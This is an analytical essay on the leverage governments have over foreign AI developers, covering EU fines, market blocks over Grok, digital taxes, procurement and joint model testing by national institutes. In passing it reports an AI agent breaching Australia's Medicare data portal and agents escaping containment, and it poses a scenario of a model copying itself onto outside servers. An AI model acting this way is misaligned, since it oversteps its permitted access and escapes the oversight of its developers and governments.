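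A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, earns a quarter of it in the EU, and keeps 40 per cent of its EU revenue as profit. The maximum fine is €600 million, while a year's exclusion from the EU would cost it €2 billion in profit. If the developer estimates a 50 per cent chance of the fine and a 5 per cent chance of exclusion, the expected cost is €300 million for the fine and €100 million for exclusion.

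The threat of American retaliation makes both penalties less likely. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission was willing to announce that fine, but officials deciding on the first large fine for an AI model will have to consider how much it damaged Europe's relations with the United States.

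### What the EU postponed

The AI Act also covers high-risk uses of AI, such as marking exams, screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed most of them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

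The amendment did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which require the EU to confront American companies. It delayed rules that the EU could enforce largely against employers, banks and schools on its own territory. This suggests that pressure from American developers was not the only reason for the delay.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and testing bodies companies need were not ready. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives regards the original proposal as deregulation presented as a reduction in paperwork. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat to industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. These explanations are compatible, because a government that already wants a delay has a good reason for one when standards are missing. A company that had put off preparing gained 16 months and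 may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

### How far the Brussels effect reaches

In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies or governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the EU market is too large to ignore. In her account, the effect also requires strict rules, the capacity to enforce them, consumers who cannot move away, and companies that find it easier to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

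AI companies can often offer different versions of a product in different markets. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that can interpret images but withheld them from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A developer can also show a warning label or turn on a filter only for European users.

A test of the underlying model is harder to confine to one market than a label is. Once a developer has tested a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, it can reuse the results in Japan or Brazil at little extra cost. If it fixes a dangerous flaw during training, it has little reason to keep the flawed version for other customers. Companies are therefore more likely to apply the EU's testing rules outside Europe than its labeling rules, if they want to sell the tested model in Europe at all.

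Governments have been less willing to follow the EU. According to Chatham House, many that might have copied it have moved away from binding rules or towards arrangements with the United States or China. It adds that the EU can be criticized for regulating with nothing to lose, because it has few frontier developers. France and Germany also weakened the EU's position by lobbying for lighter duties on foundation models because they were worried about their own competitiveness.

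A country outside the EU can benefit from European testing without copying the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI makes a model safer to comply with the Act and sells the same model in Kenya, Kenyans get a safer product. But Kenya has no say in what OpenAI tests, and European regulators have no duty to ask whether the safeguards work in Swahili.

### Grok and the pictures

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Several governments demanded that the company stop this. Nearly all of them already had laws against some of these images, and they did not negotiate a common rule.

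X first relied on users to report offending pictures. According to Marketing-Interactive, Malaysia's regulator rejected replies it received on 7 and 9 January because they did not address the risks in the tool's design. X also restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that Downing Street said this merely turned unlawful images into a "premium service", but also proved X could act quickly when it wanted to. Despite the restriction, non-paying users could still generate images through another part of the app and website.

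Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) describes them as the first countries to do so. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from X and internet providers block it. India had ordered X to act, and the European Commission had told it to keep all documents about Grok.

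On 14 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. Ofcom welcomed them but kept its investigation open. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia in early February, after the company promised safeguards.

The company gave way within days, partly because it had to give up only one feature, which few advertisers wanted to appear beside. Grok could still answer questions and draw other pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia had also already blocked the service, so their willingness to act was not in doubt, and the company had to comply to restore access.

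It is difficult to say how much the two blocks contributed. Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content* reports that X made its announcement only hours after California's attorney general had opened an investigation. California can take xAI to court in the United States, which Malaysia can't easily do. The British investigation put much more revenue at risk than either block. Indonesia and Malaysia's main contribution may have been to move first, since other governments could then threaten a ban that had already been tried.

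The EU then turned a response to one scandal into a general rule when the AI Omnibus added a ninth practice to the AI Act's list of prohibitions, covering systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The new prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

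The AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok directly, because it supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities will have to enforce it against most of the small "nudification" apps. Many of those apps' makers have no office in Europe and no reputation to protect, so regulators may have to act through app stores and payment companies instead.

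### Australia and the Medicare breach

An AI company can also cause harm in a country where it has no customers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

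The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* suggests that Australia could set conditions for AI companies to operate there, as it has for social media companies. Australia would rely on the appeal of a wealthy market where AI companies expect to grow. The article warns that a company might dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a whole bloc.

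Since December 2025, Australia has required ten large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The platforms objected, and Reddit challenged the law in court, but by mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is a substantial response, given that Meta could pay the maximum fine out of a few hours' revenue. The figure does not measure how many teenagers opened new accounts with a false age.

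The cost of complying was modest too, because advertisers pay little to reach 14-year-olds and the platforms could keep their adult users. A demand that takes away much of a company's income may have a different result. In 2021, for example, Australia planned to make platforms pay publishers for news. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week, until the government softened the law, and then signed deals with publishers. Three years later, Meta announced that it would not renew them.

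When Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 and was still blocking it more than two years later. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. A search engine loses much of its value without news, while a social network can manage without it. To predict whether a company will comply, a government therefore has to consider how much the company would lose by dropping the affected feature, as well as how much the whole market is worth.

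It looks much easier for Australia to make AI firms report incidents quickly than to make them redesign their agents. Sending a report takes OpenAI very little effort, and the government could make reporting a condition of selling to Australian agencies and banks. With such a rule, the government would probably have learned of the Medicare breach in June. The rule would not have prevented the breach, because an agent running on a foreign server can reach an Australian website whether or not its developer sells anything in Australia.

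Governments could also make permission to build data centres conditional on compliance, since they control zoning and electricity connections. In November the Philippines refused, for the time being, to sign a deal for new data centres that would have operated under American law. The Lowy Institute notes that a day later Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. If he imposes the tax, companies will want fewer foreign sites, and control over building permission will give governments less leverage.

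### Canada drops its digital tax

Canada's digital services tax was meant to make large technology companies pay 3 per cent of certain revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Some companies had prepared to comply, and Google had been charging Canadian advertisers an extra 2.5 per cent since October 2024 to help cover the tax.

On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Canada announced two days later that it would abandon the tax, and the talks resumed. Pressure from the US government was enough to make Canada drop the tax, so the companies did not have to threaten to leave.

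Canada gave way so quickly because US tariffs could have cost its exporters much more than the tax would raise. Its budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells well over C$500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a tariff that reduced those sales by 1 per cent would have cost exporters more than C$5 billion in revenue. Once this was obvious to everyone, Canada's threat to collect the tax was no longer credible.

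Other governments have resisted similar pressure. Britain kept its 2 per cent digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. It depended less on the American market than Canada did, and it had been collecting its tax since 2020, while Canada had not yet collected any money when it dropped its own. A rule already in force may be easier to defend than one about to start.

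The United States has also been writing limits on digital rules into its trade deals. In October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies. A month later, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. South Korea's promise leaves more room for dispute, because a safety test that applies equally to all developers will still fall mostly on American ones if they make most of the advanced models.

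The trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars each member from demanding a program's source code as a condition of letting a company from another member sell it there. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation. Canada would therefore have trouble making every American AI developer hand over its source code for testing before a launch, but could require it when investigating an accident. It is unclear whether the rule also covers a model's weights.

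These commitments can weaken a coalition before it forms. If one of the four states in the earlier example has promised the United States not to adopt a certain rule, the other three put only 120 at stake, which falls just short at an 80 per cent chance of action.

### Five levers compared

Shutting a company out of the market is only one way to apply pressure. The table compares it with four others.

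| Lever | What the company could lose | What a small state can do alone | What usually takes a coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market access | Sales in the country | Block an app or ban a particular use | Getting a developer to change a model it sells worldwide |
| Public procurement | Government contracts | Refuse to buy systems that fail its conditions | Getting a large supplier to change its standard terms |
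| Liability | Damages and legal costs | Let people sue, especially where the company or its local partner has assets | Collecting from a company with no assets in the country |
| Data access | Records or language data that could improve its products | Withhold data that the state controls | Keeping the company from getting similar data next door |
| Chokepoints | Machines, chips or memory that it needs | Restrict exports, if it hosts an important supplier | Withstanding retaliation and preventing rivals from filling the gap |

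Public procurement is the easiest tool for a small state to use, because a government needs no power over a company to refuse to buy its product. However, a large supplier can reject a small ministry's terms, and procurement does not affect products sold only to private customers.

Whether a state can make a foreign AI company pay damages or fines depends on where the company keeps its money. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let an injured person sue the importer or the maker's European representative if the maker is outside the EU. In a small country with no such representative to sue, the injured person may have to ask an American court to enforce a judgment against the maker. Many US states will enforce a foreign award of damages under certain conditions, but the model law they use excludes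 foreign fines and taxes. An injured person who wins damages may therefore have a better chance of collecting than a regulator that imposed a fine.

Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that British and Australian regulators investigated together, shows how hard it can be to make a foreign firm comply. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Since it already had Europeans' photographs, it did not need access to the European market to keep using them.

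A state can bargain with data mainly before a company receives it. A country with good national health records can demand safety tests or local jobs in return for giving a developer access. Once the developer has trained a model on the records, the state can't easily take back what the model has learned. A state that supplies new records over time keeps its influence longer, provided that no neighbour offers similar data on easier terms.

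Chokepoints are powerful but badly suited to enforcing most AI rules. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting them to make one AI developer publish a test result, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, along with ASML. The developer could keep using the chips it already had, and its competitors would face the same shortage of new chips even if they had published all their test results.

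The Dutch do not have full control over these machines, because ASML builds their light sources in San Diego, which gives the United States a way to respond. South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory is similar, because the third large supplier, after SK Hynix and Samsung, is the American company Micron. Control over these supplies may help countries defend their own access to AI, but using it to enforce rules makes sense only for something as serious as a treaty on dangerous AI, which would aim to slow the whole industry.

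### Use at home and development abroad

A government can regulate how people use AI in its country with little outside help, because the users are within its jurisdiction. It can forbid employers to screen applicants with an untested system, or require hospitals to keep a doctor responsible for each diagnosis. A hospital will then ask its supplier for evidence that the system works. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can buy another product, so the government does not have to fine the foreign supplier.

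A single country can sometimes make a developer change how it treats local users. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. Within a month, OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and had restored the service. These changes cost OpenAI little money, and it faced similar questions elsewhere in Europe.

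The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the model, because its weights were public. In such cases the state has to regulate the businesses that host or use the model, because the developer may have no sales in the country to lose.

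Rules on development are much harder to enforce from abroad. The AI Act comes closest to doing so, because a developer that sells a model in the EU must explain how it assessed and reduced the model's risks. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption covers the summer's escapes. The Commission can ask OpenAI how it contains its agents because OpenAI sells other models in Europe, but it is uncertain whether the Commission could fine the company over an agent still in testing.

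A company could also avoid pressure from foreign governments by using its most dangerous model only internally. A foreign government could not threaten to restrict that model's sales, although it could threaten to restrict sales of the company's other products if its law allowed that. Ordinary criminal law still applies if an AI agent breaks into a computer system, but prosecutors often have to prove that somebody intended the break-in, which is difficult when the agent acted against its developer's wishes.

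The EU's diplomacy suggests that it does not expect its market to be enough to make AI firms comply. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, European leaders renewed their push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A change in American law would bind the leading American developers during training as well as after release, and the United States would have no reason to retaliate against its own law.

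Smaller states can ask for things that developers already produce. OpenAI and Anthropic have to give the EU documents about their models, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Chile could require copies of the same documents as a condition of sales to its banks and ministries. Suppose complying costs a company 5 rather than 100, because it has already done the work, and losing those sales would cost it 40. The company would then have a financial reason to comply if it believed there was more than a one-in-eight chance that Chile would block the sales.

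## Whether joint research and testing leads to common rules

If Chile obtained the safety documents that OpenAI files in Brussels, it would still need experts who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Few governments employ such experts, and several have pooled theirs by testing AI models together. Some writers expect this joint work to lead to common rules. Institutes that run the same test must first agree on a method. That method can then become a technical standard, and parliaments can require companies to meet it.

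If joint research and testing does lead to common rules, a state with little leverage can start with joint testing, which hardly anyone opposes, and expect agreement on rules, the harder part, to follow. If it doesn't, the state may spend years refining tests that no company has to pass.

### From a Japanese proposal to a code of conduct

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many overlapping forums will govern AI better than one central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forums can hand work to one another and try different approaches at once, and if one stalls, the others can carry on. Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement with the internet, whose technical protocols come from a loose set of organisations in which governments play a limited part.

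Their main example is the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed a study of AI to the group's digital ministers. The G7 gave the project to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which developed it into ethical principles that 44 countries took up. After the release of ChatGPT, Japan used its next G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in late 2023. Another 49 governments joined a group supporting the code, and in 2024 the OECD worked out how companies would report their compliance with it.

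Some of this shared work did end up in law. OECD members agreed on a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use very similar wording. But a shared definition is easy to keep, and duties on companies have made less progress toward becoming law. Reporting under the Hiroshima code is still voluntary a decade after Japan's proposal.

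Joint testing can also lead to common rules through technical standards. A joint committee of the main international standards bodies, with members from 59 countries, had published 21 AI standards by early 2025 and was working on eight more. Companies can use standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Kerry and colleagues point out that the Act favours international ones. A testing method could therefore gain legal weight in Europe if a standards committee adopted it. But setting standards can be slow, and the EU gave missing standards as its official reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI.

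### Compatible emergency plans

Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a registry of emergency plans for when safety measures fail. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what they would do, at what point and with what resources.

Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers. The developer's plan is to wait until the cloud company confirms the copy, while the cloud company's plan is to wait for the developer's request before it inspects a customer's servers. Each plan looks sensible alone, but someone who read both in advance would notice that together they would leave the copy running.

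The companies would need only compatible procedures, not identical plans or even the same idea of what counts as dangerous. A few laboratories or two governments could therefore start before others joined.

Shared science might also make strict rules easier to agree on. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a disaster. When they were unsure where the danger began, they contributed too little, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster. Governments that tested models together might agree on where the danger begins, and each would then have more reason to expect the others to act.

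Mengesha acknowledges that a company may file a plan it does not intend to follow. A developer gains nothing by confusing its cloud provider, but it may gain a lot by keeping a profitable model running after its plan requires it to stop. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds and lose them if they fail to act. Somebody would need the legal power to collect those bonds, so the registry would depend on a binding rule when a company has a reason to cheat.

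### What rivals can safely work on together

Rivals have to be more careful about what they share than allies such as the G7 countries. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical safety work in which rivals such as the United States and China might cooperate. These are verification mechanisms, which check claims such as how much computing power a company used to train a model; protocols, which are written procedures and definitions; infrastructure, which means shared computers and software for safety research; and evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

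They consider four risks in each area. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than it helps one's own side, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. The table combines the first two risks.

| Area | More capable AI, in general or for a rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Low if the parties check only agreed claims | Inspectors may learn about chips or a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
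| Protocols | Low, because they write down what all sides already know | Low if they avoid sensitive subjects | No access to AI systems, though states may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Tools for safety research may also speed up other research | Details of national computer systems | Partners may misuse shared computers or plant backdoors |
| Evaluations | Methods for finding a model's full abilities may also improve it | High for cyber or weapons tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared question sets, higher if partners get special access to models |

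Verification and protocols are the areas best suited to joint work. With verification, the parties can decide in advance what each will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners can also reduce the risk of a hidden flaw in the verification software by publishing it and paying outsiders to find bugs.

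Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A government that shares a better technique for testing a rival's model may also help improve that model.

These ratings are judgements and cover only the risks, so an area can be safe to work on without being very useful. Protocols are safe partly because they reveal nothing new. Verification is more useful for a treaty because, in Fearon's model, a deal is easier to sustain when each side can detect cheating quickly, and better verification speeds up detection.

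Evidence from Bucknall and colleagues also suggests that joint research does not lead to common rules by itself. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Yet the two governments did not hold their first dedicated talks on AI until 2024. This is a weak test because most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, but scientists can evidently work together for years while their governments agree on very little.

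### The Joint Verification Experiment

Bucknall and colleagues mention a more encouraging historical case. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It was still not in force in the 1980s, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance.

In August 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada and measured an American nuclear test with their own instruments. The next month, American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Each side could compare readings taken beside the explosion with those from distant seismic stations. The two governments signed new verification terms for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

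Joint research therefore helped make a weak rule work. But the governments had chosen the limit 14 years before the experiment, and the scientists only had to show that each side could check it. The United States and China have not agreed on any comparable limit for AI training, so a similar experiment with data centres would have no existing treaty to strengthen. An early experiment could still be worthwhile, because negotiators may be more willing to propose a limit that they know they can verify.

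### What the institutes have tested

Governments that are already friendly have done most of their joint testing through a network of public AI institutes that was founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom is its coordinator for 2026.

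The network has run three joint exercises.

| Date | Subject | What the members wanted to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | One model, tested on two software platforms | How differences in method change the results |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Whether AI graders agree with human ones, and whether results change with the language |
| July 2025 | AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | How to test systems that use tools and carry out tasks |

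None of the exercises aimed to approve or reject a product. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the first exercise, it reported lessons about method rather than the model's scores. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the other two. The United States is not on the list of participants in the second exercise in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or on the list for the third from the AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body.

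The members then tried to turn what they had learned into common guidance. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, they agreed on eight general points, such as stating an evaluation's purpose and checking how a model behaves in different languages. They left five questions open, including how much testers should publish, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

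Their first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July. Much of it is practical. For example, it recommends splitting the test questions into separate sets. Testers usually try different instructions and settings to find out how well a model can perform, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they may end up with settings that suit those questions and few others. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 5, adjust the settings on 150 and use the other 45 only for the final result.

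A regulator that relied on a foreign test would want to know that the tester had done this. Shared methods are therefore a step towards mutual recognition, but the guidance, which is for independent testers, covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also leaves out how to interpret the results. A law on dangerous models would need to specify what score is too dangerous, and the network has not tried to agree on one.

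There is also no clear example of a law, formal standard or licence that took a requirement from the joint tests. So far, the influence has mostly gone the other way. The network's guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, and cites the EU code of practice, which already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Two looser cases suggest that joint work spreads. Several other national institutes and independent testers in the United States and elsewhere now use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and each new user makes it more convenient for the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* may also have had some influence on legislation. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's SB 53, adopted the international report's three broad categories of risk, although sharing categories does not oblige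 companies to do anything.

The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That will make it more relevant to the incidents that worried regulators this year.

### Whether a company can refuse

Joint testing requires access to models, and that access is most useful before release. Leading developers have let the British institute test models before release for several years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But developers can refuse, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

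In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until American agencies had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

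The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. Three years of joint work had not given Britain a right to continue, although its good relations with the companies and Washington may have helped it regain access quickly.

The EU's AI Office has had less practice at testing models, but since August it has been able to order an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Its access comes from a law that the EU passed before the institutes' network existed, so in this case a common rule made testing possible, the reverse of the expected order.

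### Britain's plan for the middle powers

In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security. Reuters reports that other countries had become interested after the British institute tested Claude Mythos and found it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall promised guidance on testing by July, and the network delivered it. The government also wanted to work with these countries on international standards for using AI (Chandler, 2026, *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*).

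Agreements with individual countries have followed. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported that access was back. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on risks, coordinated evaluations, possible staff exchanges and work on technical standards. Britain will also share expertise and conduct joint research with Australia's new institute under a separate memorandum.

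Joint research and testing should help the smaller institutes, which can learn from Britain instead of repeating its mistakes. It does much less to get them access to models before release. If an American company withholds a model from both Britain and Canada, their joint team can test it only after release, when criminals can use it too. The partner governments could press for earlier access by asking together and agreeing that none of them will buy the model until their institutes have tested it. None of the announced partnerships includes such an agreement.

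Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another way for Britain to turn its expertise into rules. The institute would help set requirements for private companies that test AI, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. Government buyers could then require a test by a certified company for AI used in power stations or hospitals. Britain could do this without a developer's permission, and if Canada accepted the same certificates, the two would have a common rule. However, ministers would first have to widen the institute's role, which is currently security research.

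Britain will also hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Evidence from Britain's testers can inform the G20's discussions, but it can't secure that support on its own.

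### When cooperation replaces regulation

Joint work could even make rules less likely. A government that depends on a company's goodwill for early access may hesitate to regulate it. Ministers may also point to a new institute as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

Suppose a government values a safety law at 4 and its institute's early access to models at 10. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that passing the law will end that access, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the law is worth to it, so it drops the law. The expected loss is larger when the institute does better work.

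Cooperation with other countries can have the opposite effect. If partner institutes shared enough findings to replace 6 of the 10, the government would risk losing only 4. The expected loss would fall to 2, and the law would be worth passing. Testing agreements with developers can therefore discourage regulation, while agreements among governments make it less risky to regulate, provided that the partners do not all lose access together.

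Britain fits the pessimistic account fairly well. It has one of the strongest testing institutes but has not passed the AI law its government promised. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Australia may be another case. In late 2025 it announced an AI safety institute and, about a week later, published a national plan without the mandatory safeguards it had proposed for high-risk AI. But the government's economic advisers had already urged it to pause those safeguards, so the institute may have had little to do with the decision.

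There is also evidence that dependence does not stop a government from regulating. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that Britain kept its digital services tax and, in June, banned under-16s from social media. The ban went further than Australia's and drew a warning from the American embassy. By then, an agreement meant to bring £150 billion of investment to Britain was reportedly on hold, so a government afraid of losing American investment would have had good reason to avoid another dispute.

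However, a social media company can't punish Britain by withholding an unreleased AI model from its testers. The fear of losing access may therefore affect Britain's rules for frontier developers but not its other technology rules. This is roughly the pattern in Britain, though an ordinary wish for growth would also explain why it has no AI law.

The EU and South Korea, which also belong to the network, have binding AI laws, so joint testing does not prevent regulation. It probably did not cause these laws either. The EU adopted its Act in the spring of 2024, before the network existed, and South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, a month after the network's launch and after years of debate. Even the United States has moved towards a requirement. On 9 October, a new federal task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to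 The Straits Times. The escapes of AI agents over the summer explain this move better than anything the institutes had done together.

### Evidence that would decide it

The network's guidance on agents will provide a better test. If joint work leads to common rules, regulators in countries such as Canada, Kenya and Singapore should begin to require the methods in that guidance in licences or government contracts within a few years of its publication. The evidence would be stronger if the methods came from the joint exercises, since a country that copied them from NIST or the EU code would not have needed the network. Comparing members with similar non-members, such as New Zealand or Chile, would also help. If the non-members adopted the same rules at the same time, membership probably made little difference.

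The EU could provide the clearest case. If its AI Office accepted a test by Singapore's institute as evidence that a developer had met its duties under EU law, the EU would be using a shared method to apply a binding rule.

A British bill giving the institute a legal right to test models before release would be a test of whether cooperation holds regulation back. If developers threatened to withhold their models and ministers then removed that right from the bill, fear of losing access would be the most likely explanation. If Parliament passed the bill and the companies kept sharing their models, other governments would have less reason to fear passing similar laws. The 17 days without new models were too short a period to show how Britain would respond to a lasting refusal.
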